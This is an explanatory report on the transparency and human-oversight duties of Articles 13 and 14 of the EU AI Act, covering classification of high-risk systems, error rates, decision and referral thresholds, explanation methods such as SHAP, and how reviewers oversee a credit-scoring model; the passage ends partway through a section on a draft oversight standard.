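# Transparency, human oversight and risk thresholds for high-risk AI under Article 13 of the EU AI Act

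## High-risk systems, providers and deployers: the background

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages up to 2028. Two neighbouring articles, which are easily confused, deal with how people understand a high-risk AI system and how they stay in control of it.

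The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official online copy of the amended provision, requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to make it transparent enough that the organisation using it can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and to supply written instructions with it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to disregard or reverse its output. The instructions required by Article 13 must describe the oversight measures.

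Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum error rate or a confidence level below which a human must review an output. The only number in Article 14 is the minimum of two competent people who must separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it, when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. EU or national legislators may waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they find it disproportionate. Anyone who wants a threshold for human review therefore has to derive it from the errors the system makes and the harm they cause.

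### The four risk levels

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems, the next level, are legal but can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, so they must meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems carry disclosure duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other systems are minimal risk, and the Act leaves them unregulated, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

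Articles 13 and 14 belong to the high-risk level alone. This is why a request for "a threshold for each risk category" goes wrong if the categories are the four levels. No confidence score makes a banned practice lawful, and the two lower levels carry no duty of human oversight for a threshold to serve. (The disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes also go by the name of transparency, but they sit in Article 50 and protect the public, whereas Article 13 serves the organisation that uses the system.)

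Thresholds can sensibly differ between categories of high-risk use. A tool that sorts job applications and a system that controls a gas supply fall under the same two articles, but their mistakes have little in common.

### Two routes into the high-risk level

The first way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is through product safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it before it goes on sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is one of the Commission's examples.

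In 2026 the EU narrowed this route with an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment that covers only matters such as radio interference also no longer makes a system high-risk.

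Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people equally well. Where it does, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. A device manufacturer planning its oversight measures today cannot be certain how much of the two articles will apply to it.

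The second route is a list of uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, a copy of the Act's third annex, has eight areas, each with specific uses under it:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding on admission; detecting cheating in tests |
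| Employment | Filtering job applications; monitoring workers' performance |
| Essential services and benefits | Assessing creditworthiness; deciding who is eligible for public benefits |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a court to research and interpret facts and law |

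A small change of purpose can take a system off the high-risk list. The list includes systems that match a face against many people's records, but not those that only check that a person is who they claim to be. It also includes credit scoring, but not software that detects financial fraud.

A system on the list is exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document that judgement before putting the system on the market, and must also register the system. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to abolish the registration requirement, but the Parliament and the Council refused. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate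 someone, and the legal definition mentions a person's economic situation, so a credit-scoring system will hardly ever qualify for the exemption.

Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's high-risk classification. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) draws this point from the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6. A provider therefore cannot put a person at the end of the process and then argue that it no longer has a duty to make oversight effective.

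The Commission missed the Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for those guidelines and published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. Businesses could propose changes until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), which also warns that the Article 6(3) exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. A compliance vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted one.

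The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not be binding even in their final form. Their introduction reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice of the European Union and leaves the requirements for high-risk systems to separate guidelines, still to come. The draft helps a company find out whether Articles 13 and 14 apply to its system, but it does not explain how to choose a threshold.

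### Providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility mainly between two roles. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a system for its own lending is both. The loan applicant is neither, and has no right under Article 13 to the system's instructions for use.

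Classification of an AI system as high-risk starts from its intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The provider also chooses the oversight measures, either building them into the system or identifying them for the deployer to carry out. The deployer knows things the provider may not, such as who its applicants are, how many staff it can spare for reviews, and what happens to a person after a refusal. Setting a threshold for human review requires knowledge from both the provider and the deployer.

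A deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or puts a system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A bank that makes a general text-analysis tool rank loan applicants would be in this position. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider is no longer that system's provider, but it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one, in which case the bank would have to measure the tool's errors without that provider's help.

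Some deployers of Annex III systems must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using the system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems classified as high-risk through Annex I.

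The amendment's recitals attribute the delay to missing technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The standards are directly relevant to risk thresholds. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and once the Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the others, so providers who want to prepare early have little official material to work from.

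The Act applies to systems placed on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley interprets this as a rule about types and models, which would let a provider keep selling new units of an unchanged model. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 and then left unchanged could stay outside Articles 13 and 14 indefinitely. The amendment does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether changing the score at which the system flags an applicant would count.

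Providers and deployers of systems already on the market and intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Cooley's table presents 2030 as the deadline for all systems intended for public authorities, including new ones. That looks like a misreading, since the date appears in the paragraph on existing systems. A new system sold to a benefits office in 2028 would have to comply from the start.

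### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Many high-risk systems produce a score and then turn it into a category. A credit-scoring system might score each applicant's risk of default (failure to repay) and flag everyone above a certain value. The score at which the category changes is called the decision threshold.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 100 would default and 900 would repay. The system flags 150 applicants, including 70 who would default.

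| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system flags 80 of the 900 people who would repay (8.9%). These are false positives, where "positive" means only that the system raised a flag. It passes 30 of the 100 people who would default (30%), and these are false negatives.

In the same table, 80 of the 150 flags, more than half, fall on people who would have repaid. The system classifies 890 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 89%, but a system that never flagged anybody would classify 900 correctly. A provider who quotes only the system's accuracy tells the deployer almost nothing about who is affected by its mistakes.

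Lowering the decision threshold means that a smaller risk is enough for a flag. The system then catches some of the 30 defaulters it had missed, but it also flags some of the 820 reliable applicants it had passed. If the threshold is raised instead, the system stops flagging some of the 80 reliable applicants it had wrongly flagged, but it also misses some of the 70 defaulters it had caught. A threshold low enough to flag everyone produces 900 false positives and no false negatives, while one high enough to flag no one produces 100 false negatives and no false positives. Changing the threshold alone cannot reduce both kinds of error at once. That requires scores that better separate defaulters from reliable applicants.

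Where to set the threshold between the extremes depends on how much harm each error does, and to whom. A false positive may deprive an applicant of a home and the bank of some interest. With a false negative, the bank loses its money and the borrower can be left with a debt they could never afford. A bank that counts only its own losses will probably choose a different threshold from one that also counts the applicant's.

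Human review adds another setting, the referral threshold, which is the confidence below which an output goes to a reviewer before it takes effect. In the loan example, the referred applicants would typically be those whose scores lie close to the decision threshold, where the system is least sure which side they belong on. They will include some of the 80 and some of the 30, and how many of those errors disappear depends on whether the reviewer judges these cases better than the system did.

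## What Article 13 requires

Article 13 has three paragraphs. The first governs how a provider builds a high-risk AI system, and the other two govern the instructions for use that come with it. The 2026 amendment did not change the article's wording, so earlier commentary on the final Act still applies.

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret and use the output. In the European Commission's consolidated text, transparency is sufficient if its type and degree are appropriate for the provider and the deployer to meet their other obligations under the Act. A bank, for example, must monitor a credit-scoring system on the basis of the instructions for use. If the bank cannot tell from those instructions that the system has started to flag the wrong people, the system is arguably not transparent enough.

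Paragraph 2 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to find, understand and use what is in them. It is hard to make instructions both concise and complete. A full table of error rates at every possible threshold is complete, but a benefits office without a statistician may not be able to use it.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties of their own, offer a little guidance. *Recital 72*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that some AI systems are opaque and complex, and that deployers need help to fulfil their own duties. Its closing lines, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, recommend illustrative examples of a system's limitations and of its intended and precluded uses. They also say that providers should take into account the "needs and foreseeable knowledge" of their target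 deployers. The same credit model might therefore need one set of instructions for a large bank's risk department and a plainer one for a small lender.

### The minimum content, and what to measure for it

Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of the instructions. Much of it is administrative, such as the provider's contact details. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and finds that most are about processes and documents, while only a minority directly address risks specific to AI. Six items in paragraph 3 are relevant to thresholds. The last column of this table is an interpretation, since the Act prescribes no measurements.

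| Point | Information required | Qualifier | What a provider could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(ii) | Level of accuracy, its metrics, and circumstances that may change it | None | False positive and false negative rates at the supplied threshold and at settings near it |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances of use or foreseeable misuse that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | None | Errors, and who bears them, when a deployer uses the system in ways the provider advises against |
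| (b)(v) | Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" | Both error rates for each group, with the number of cases behind each rate |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output | "where applicable" | How often each outcome occurred at each score |
| (c) | Changes the provider has fixed in advance | "if any" | Error rates before and after each planned change |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | None | How many cases go to a reviewer at each referral threshold |

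The article does not name a metric for accuracy, so the provider in the loan example could declare only the 89% figure, though that would be hard to call complete. Another reason to declare both error rates is that a deployer will later use the declared figure as the benchmark for checking the system.

Overall accuracy can even rise while the system's flags become less reliable. Suppose the system moves to a lender where only 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, instead of 100, and both error rates stay the same. It now catches 35 defaulters and wrongly flags about 84 of the 950 people who would repay. Accuracy rises from 89% to 90%, but 71% of the flags are wrong, up from 53%. A provider who knows this should list the default rate among the circumstances that affect performance, because a reviewer at the second lender will see mostly false alarms.

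Foreseeable misuse can be as ordinary as a busy lender treating a flag as a refusal when the provider intended it to prompt a closer look at the application. In the original example, that would turn away 80 reliable applicants in every 1,000. Recital 72 includes the deployer's own actions among the circumstances that the instructions should cover, and moving the decision threshold is one such action. Deployers who can move it need to know the error rates at each available setting.

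Performance figures for a group need to include the sample size. If a test set contains only 20 defaulters from some group and the system misses six of them, the measured miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 52%. Without the sample size, a deployer might set a separate threshold for the group to correct a difference that doesn't exist.

For point (b)(vii), the most useful measurement is calibration, which is whether, for example, 20% of the applicants with a score of 0.2 actually default. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into lists of checks and tests. It includes a test of whether confidence scores match the model's performance, under technical robustness and safety (Article 15). Calibration belongs in the instructions too, because a deployer cannot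 interpret a confidence score without knowing how far to trust it.

Pre-determined changes are those the provider had already settled at the initial conformity assessment. A provider who plans to retrain a model every quarter, or to let deployers move a threshold within a fixed range, could describe the plan here and give the error rates at both ends of the range. The provider can also use the maintenance schedule to state how often to recheck the threshold, and deployers can use the logs to count how often reviewers overrule the system.

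Most of this information goes out of date when the model changes. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to Article 13, separates general facts about a system, such as its intended purpose, from facts about the particular model inside it, such as its accuracy, its performance for specific groups of people and its oversight measures. A provider who releases a new model but leaves the old model's error rates in the instructions has therefore supplied incorrect instructions. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) recommends that each release include a changelog that also covers changes in known risks and limitations.

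### What the qualifiers leave open

Article 13 always requires providers to report accuracy, but requires them to report it by group only "when appropriate", and gives no test for when that is. Group figures are hardly relevant to a system that regulates gas pressure. Leaving them out is hard to justify for a credit or hiring system, but the provider makes the first decision, and a deployer who receives no group figures may not know whether the provider judged them inappropriate or never measured them.

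The phrase "where applicable" in the point on interpreting outputs is harder to explain, because paragraph 1 already requires every high-risk system, without exception, to be interpretable by its deployer. Perhaps the drafters had in mind systems whose output is a physical action, such as closing a valve, where there is no score to read. A provider of a scoring system would be unwise to rely on the phrase, since omitting this information under paragraph 3 would probably breach paragraph 1.

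The level of detail is also open. Schnurr points out that the Act gives deployers only a selection of what providers must document, and that summaries can protect trade secrets and make the instructions readable. The summary must still be detailed enough for the deployer to draw useful conclusions. For the format, Schnurr starts from the model card, a short standard document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, and adds information about risks and the system around the model.

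### Explainable models or usable information

The main dispute about Article 13 is over what "interpret" means. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 0.3. Interpreting it might mean knowing what the number stands for, for instance that about 30 in 100 applicants with that score default. That requires good documentation and testing. It might also mean knowing why this applicant received 0.3 and the previous one 0.1, which requires either a model simple enough for people to follow or a separate technique that produces explanations.

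The disagreement began before the Act was adopted. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) noted that the draft article left open what interpretability requires technically. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) treated the draft as requiring explainability, a requirement that the instructions for use would partly satisfy. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) found no reference to explainability in the Act and no tangible threshold for transparency, but it quoted the Commission's 2021 proposal. The adopted article does mention explanation in point (b)(iv), which requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

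Schnurr argues that Article 13 generally requires information that deployers can use. In his view, knowing a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can be enough to interpret its outputs, and only severe risks in particular fields would justify requiring interpretable models or explanation techniques. He cites an earlier analysis of the Commission's draft by Panigutti and colleagues, who also found no obligation to use explainable AI. Schnurr's paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in a less demanding reading. CERRE states that the supporters bear no responsibility for the contents, and the argument can be checked against the text of Article 13.

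*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) interprets Articles 13 and 14 together as requiring explanations, at least implicitly. Under this reading, an explanation must not leave out factors that influenced the output, must stay stable when the input changes slightly, and must be hard to manipulate, but it need not be short. The researchers scored ten explanation methods on these properties. SHAP, a widely used technique that divides a prediction among the inputs, scored highest for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84 out of 1. The scores are rough, because the researchers took initial ratings from ChatGPT and changed every one after reviewing the literature, and each rating is meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set. The researchers warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

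The wording favours Schnurr on the general rule. If every high-risk system had to explain its outputs, it would be odd to require a description of that capability only "where applicable". The strongest support for the opposing view is point (d), which refers without qualification to technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. But a well-tested confidence display would seem to be such a measure, even though it does not explain why the system gave a particular score. The courts have not yet had to decide the question because the article does not apply until December 2027.

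Much of the work on thresholds requires interpreting outputs only in the first sense. To decide which cases go to a reviewer, a provider has to know how often outputs at each score are wrong. The reasons for an output become more important later, when the reviewer must decide whether to overrule the system.

### An accurate model that reports only a score

An accurate but opaque credit model that gives a loan officer only a number between 0 and 1 fails on either reading of Article 13, because the officer doesn't know whether 0.3 is high. The provider could add the observed default rate at each score, both error rates, the types of applicant for whom the model performs badly, and advice on when to distrust it. Schnurr would probably accept that, since he suggests that telling the user how uncertain a particular output is can sometimes reduce risk better than explaining the output. Sovrano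 and colleagues would presumably still object that the officer isn't told what drove the score.

Whether the objection matters in practice depends on what the officer can see besides the score. An officer who has the applicant's payslips and bank statements can form an independent view and compare it with the score, while one who sees only the score can either accept it or guess.

The provider could switch to a simpler model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree. According to Schnurr, this regularly reduces accuracy, although the loss is smaller for tabular data than for text or video, and some researchers deny that there is a general trade-off. He also mentions evidence that people can sometimes predict a black-box model's outputs better than those of a supposedly interpretable one. A provider who gives up accuracy for interpretability should at least test whether reviewers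 understand the simpler model.

### A system built on another company's language model

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a more difficult case. Their example is a recruitment system that uses another company's language model, without further training, to read CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The company that builds the recruitment system is the provider under the Act and is responsible for compliance, but it may have no access to the language model's training data or inner workings. Punzi and colleagues warn that this lack of access also makes it hard for the deployer to oversee the system, and that applicants bear the consequences.

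Article 13 has no exception for a provider who cannot inspect the inside of a component, but point (b)(vi) gives some flexibility. It requires input specifications "or any other relevant information" about the training, validation and testing data, and only when appropriate. The provider can specify which documents the system accepts and describe its own test set. It can also measure how the whole system scores new CVs without access to the training data.

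If the provider tests on CVs that were already public, it cannot rule out that the language model saw them in training, which would inflate the results. It also cannot list pre-determined changes if its supplier may replace the model at any time, and a threshold set on one version may be wrong for the next. Schnurr explains that Article 25(4) requires providers and their suppliers to agree by contract on the information and technical access needed for compliance. For a threshold, the most valuable terms would be a fixed model version and notice before it changes. A provider that can get neither will find it difficult to justify the accuracy figure in its instructions.

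### Explanations that may not match the model

The last hard case is a system that does offer explanations, produced after the fact by a technique such as SHAP. For an input x with d features (age, income and so on), SHAP writes the model's prediction as a sum:

f(x) = Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x) + E(f(X))

The last term is the average prediction, and each Φ is the contribution credited to one feature. The arithmetic is exact, but a person may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Schnurr reports that explanation techniques can misrepresent what the model did, and that people adapt their decisions to explanations, including in later cases that the explanation did not cover. A plausible but wrong explanation can therefore be worse for a reviewer than no explanation.

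*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated, as income and savings usually are. The feature ranked "most important" can change when the developer retrains the same model with a different random starting point. According to the paper, a provider who relies on SHAP rankings from a single model therefore fails Article 13(1) whenever features are correlated.

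That legal conclusion goes too far. A deployer uses one trained model, and a ranking can describe that model correctly even if retraining would produce a different ranking. Sovrano and colleagues rate SHAP as usually stable for a fixed model and input. The instability becomes a problem when the provider retrains the model and two applicants with the same file and score, one in March and one in April, receive different main reasons. The paper's other legal point is stronger: because the instability is now known, a provider whose deployers rely on such rankings should disclose it as a known circumstance that can create risks.

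In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose making such explanations safer to use by adding an Explanation Card, a short text or chart that sets out which conclusions the reader may draw. The provider has to work out these conclusions by testing the model on inputs close to the case being explained. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg co-wrote both this paper and the sceptical 2022 paper on post-hoc explanations.

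The first example is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the difference over the next two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more, and that saving more than $14,000 won't hurt her chances. With a complicated model, either assumption may be false.

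Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into conditions that the provider can check. Applicants get the loan if f(x) ≥ t, where t is the decision threshold. The suggested change leads to a new point, and the advice is stable if every point within some box around it also satisfies f(x) ≥ t. A second form of stability requires the same change to work for similar applicants. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. A box too small for any real person to stay inside is of no use, and the card shows this.

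According to the card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, a refused applicant should open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card also includes a warning that this advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, which hardly anyone would guess from the advice alone.

The second card is for a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. The doctor is a deployer, the audience of Article 13. The SHAP value for age is negative for a patient of 43 and around zero for patients of 53, so the doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the younger patient were older. Günther and colleagues show a case where the prediction falls with age instead. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a plot of the SHAP values for age alone does not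 show that.

The conclusion would be safe if the model were additive, meaning that each feature had a separate effect. Few useful models are additive, but some are nearly so for patients who resemble each other. If, within such a group, each SHAP value has a variance of at most ε when its own feature is held fixed, then an additive model matches the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. With ten features the bound is 100ε, so it is useful only if the SHAP values vary very little. Two dotted lines on the card show the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age is varied for each of the 50 most similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as showing the effect of age.

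The cards only partly resolve the dispute. They give a good account of how to offer explanations responsibly, but they do not settle whether a provider must offer them. Paragraph 2 requires correct instructions, so a provider who presents SHAP values as the model's reasons, without warning about cases like the one above, will have trouble complying. Günther and colleagues claim only that the cards could help with Article 13. They designed the cards for tabular data, so the cards would not suit a language model that reads CVs, and they did not test whether the cards reduce misreadings, which they leave to future studies. The heart-disease card is also fairly technical, and a hurried doctor may skip the dotted lines.

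### Duties that resemble Article 13

Several other provisions also require someone to disclose information about an AI system.

| Provision | Who informs whom | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | How to interpret and use the system |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider informs authorities and assessment bodies | Technical documentation that lets them check compliance |
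| Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs the people exposed | Notice that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content |
| Article 86 | Deployer informs an affected person | The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Data controller informs the person | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

Article 50 notices became due on 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Article 13 applies much later. The notice requirement does not depend on whether a system is high-risk. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could need both a notice for the applicants and instructions for the employer, and the notice would not cover error rates.

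The technical documentation overlaps with the instructions for use but is more detailed. For example, a provider could give an assessment body the full record of how it tested thresholds, and give the deployer a one-page summary with the resulting error rates.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers the Annex III uses except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In Schnurr's reading, the person can demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not of its output.

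Data protection law already goes further than that. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU on its judgment in the case, sets out what the customer could demand. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

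The judgment affects what deployers will need from providers, although it does not interpret Article 13. A lender that relies on automated credit decisions and buys an opaque scoring system may have to explain individual refusals, and it can't do so with only a score and an error rate. Telling applicants how different data would have changed the result means giving them a counterfactual, with the instability that Günther and colleagues describe. They suggest that deployers could base their explanations to affected people on the cards that providers supply under Article 13. A lender would be wise to require similar information in its contract, however "sufficiently transparent" is interpreted.

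### The draft transparency standard

Providers who want more precise requirements are waiting for prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on AI transparency. *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems*, an article from the German technology association VDE dated 3 November 2026, still describes the standard as a draft. Complying with it therefore does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

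The transparency draft also seems to be behind the other parts of the same series. The logging draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 (iTeh, *prEN 18229-1*), and the German consultation on the human oversight draft ran until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives no comparable date for the transparency draft.

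The numbering has changed, which makes older references unreliable. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry for a project that began in May 2025, lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on accuracy and robustness. The Serbian standards body's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026) still listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3 in March 2026. In a compliance plan from last year, "18229-2" may refer to a different subject.

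StandICT.eu describes the draft transparency standard as a set of terms, concepts, requirements and guidance that is not specific to any sector. A standard that covers both border control and hiring is unlikely to set an error rate or a referral threshold for either. Schnurr recommends separate guidelines or standards for each field, with agreed metrics and test procedures. Until those exist, each provider will have to choose its own measurements and justify them in the instructions.

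## What human oversight means in Article 14

Providers write the instructions for use partly for the reviewer, the person at the deployer who oversees the system and can overrule it. Article 14 sets out what the reviewer must be able to do and how the provider and deployer share the work of making that possible.

### The aim, and how much oversight is enough

Human oversight aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" that a high-risk system creates in its intended use or foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's consolidated text adds that this applies in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. The reviewer therefore deals mainly with this residual risk. A provider who could halve a credit model's errors with better data should do that first, rather than leave them for a loan officer to find.

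The aim also limits what counts as oversight. A bank that has an officer review only its largest loans is guarding against its own losses. In the earlier example, where the system wrongly flagged 80 reliable applicants out of 1,000, this review would not protect those who wanted small loans.

Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but Article 14 gives no scale for any of these. A credit model that refuses applicants on its own needs more oversight than one that advises an officer, and a model for mortgages needs more oversight than a model for €200 overdrafts.

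No general rule requires a person to examine every output. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, writes in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. Referral thresholds depend on the absence of such a rule because they are meant to let some outputs take effect without review.

### Five abilities

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply a system that enables the reviewer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column gives examples.

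| Point | The reviewer must be able to | What this might mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the model performs badly for self-employed people, and noticing when the number of flags doubles |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that more than half of all flags fall on people who would repay |
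| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing how many applicants with a score of 0.3 default |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approving a flagged applicant |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it in a safe state | Halting automatic refusals while new applications wait in a queue |

Point (b) is weaker than it looks because the provider only has to enable the reviewer to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. A reviewer can know about this bias and still accept every flag.

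Point (d) applies "in any particular situation", which matters when a system refers only some cases to a person. Suppose it sends doubtful cases to an officer and refuses the other flagged applicants automatically. The officer can't override those automatic refusals if the system never shows them. The system should at least let the officer open any case, for example after a complaint.

### What the provider builds and whom the deployer assigns

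A provider can combine built-in oversight measures with ones the deployer carries out. A credit-scoring company could build a screen that hides the score until a bank's loan officer has recorded a first opinion. It could also write in the instructions that no officer should review more than 25 flagged applications a day, but only the bank can enforce that limit.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers may decide how to organise their own staff and resources, as long as they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

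The Act doesn't define authority or support. An officer who needs a manager's signature to approve a flagged applicant, but not to refuse one, has less authority than the job description suggests. Support presumably includes time. If a bank's system flags 150 applications a day, one officer working eight hours has just over three minutes for each. If reviewing a file properly takes 20 minutes, the bank needs seven officers.

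The European Data Protection Supervisor's report on automated decision-making (EDPS, 2025) recommends that organisations allow enough time for review. It also examines the assumptions that human overseers are able to do the task and that they have "fitting intentions". A bank that pays its officers by the number of files they close gives them a reason to agree with the system, which could undermine the second assumption.

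Reviewers are often the first to notice a problem, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to act on what they find. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use of the system. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but this does not satisfy their duty to assign competent reviewers.

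### Three kinds of measure in the draft standard

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, is supposed to turn Article 14 into requirements that providers can follow. The German standards institute DIN sells the text and publishes the table of contents, which divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The table of contents doesn't define these terms, so the descriptions below rely on their ordinary meanings.

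In retrospective review, a person examines outputs after the system produces them and often after they have taken effect. For example, an auditor might check a sample of last month's loan refusals. This requires a rule for choosing the sample, but no referral threshold. The auditor may be able to reverse a wrong refusal, but perhaps only after the applicant has lost the house the loan was for.

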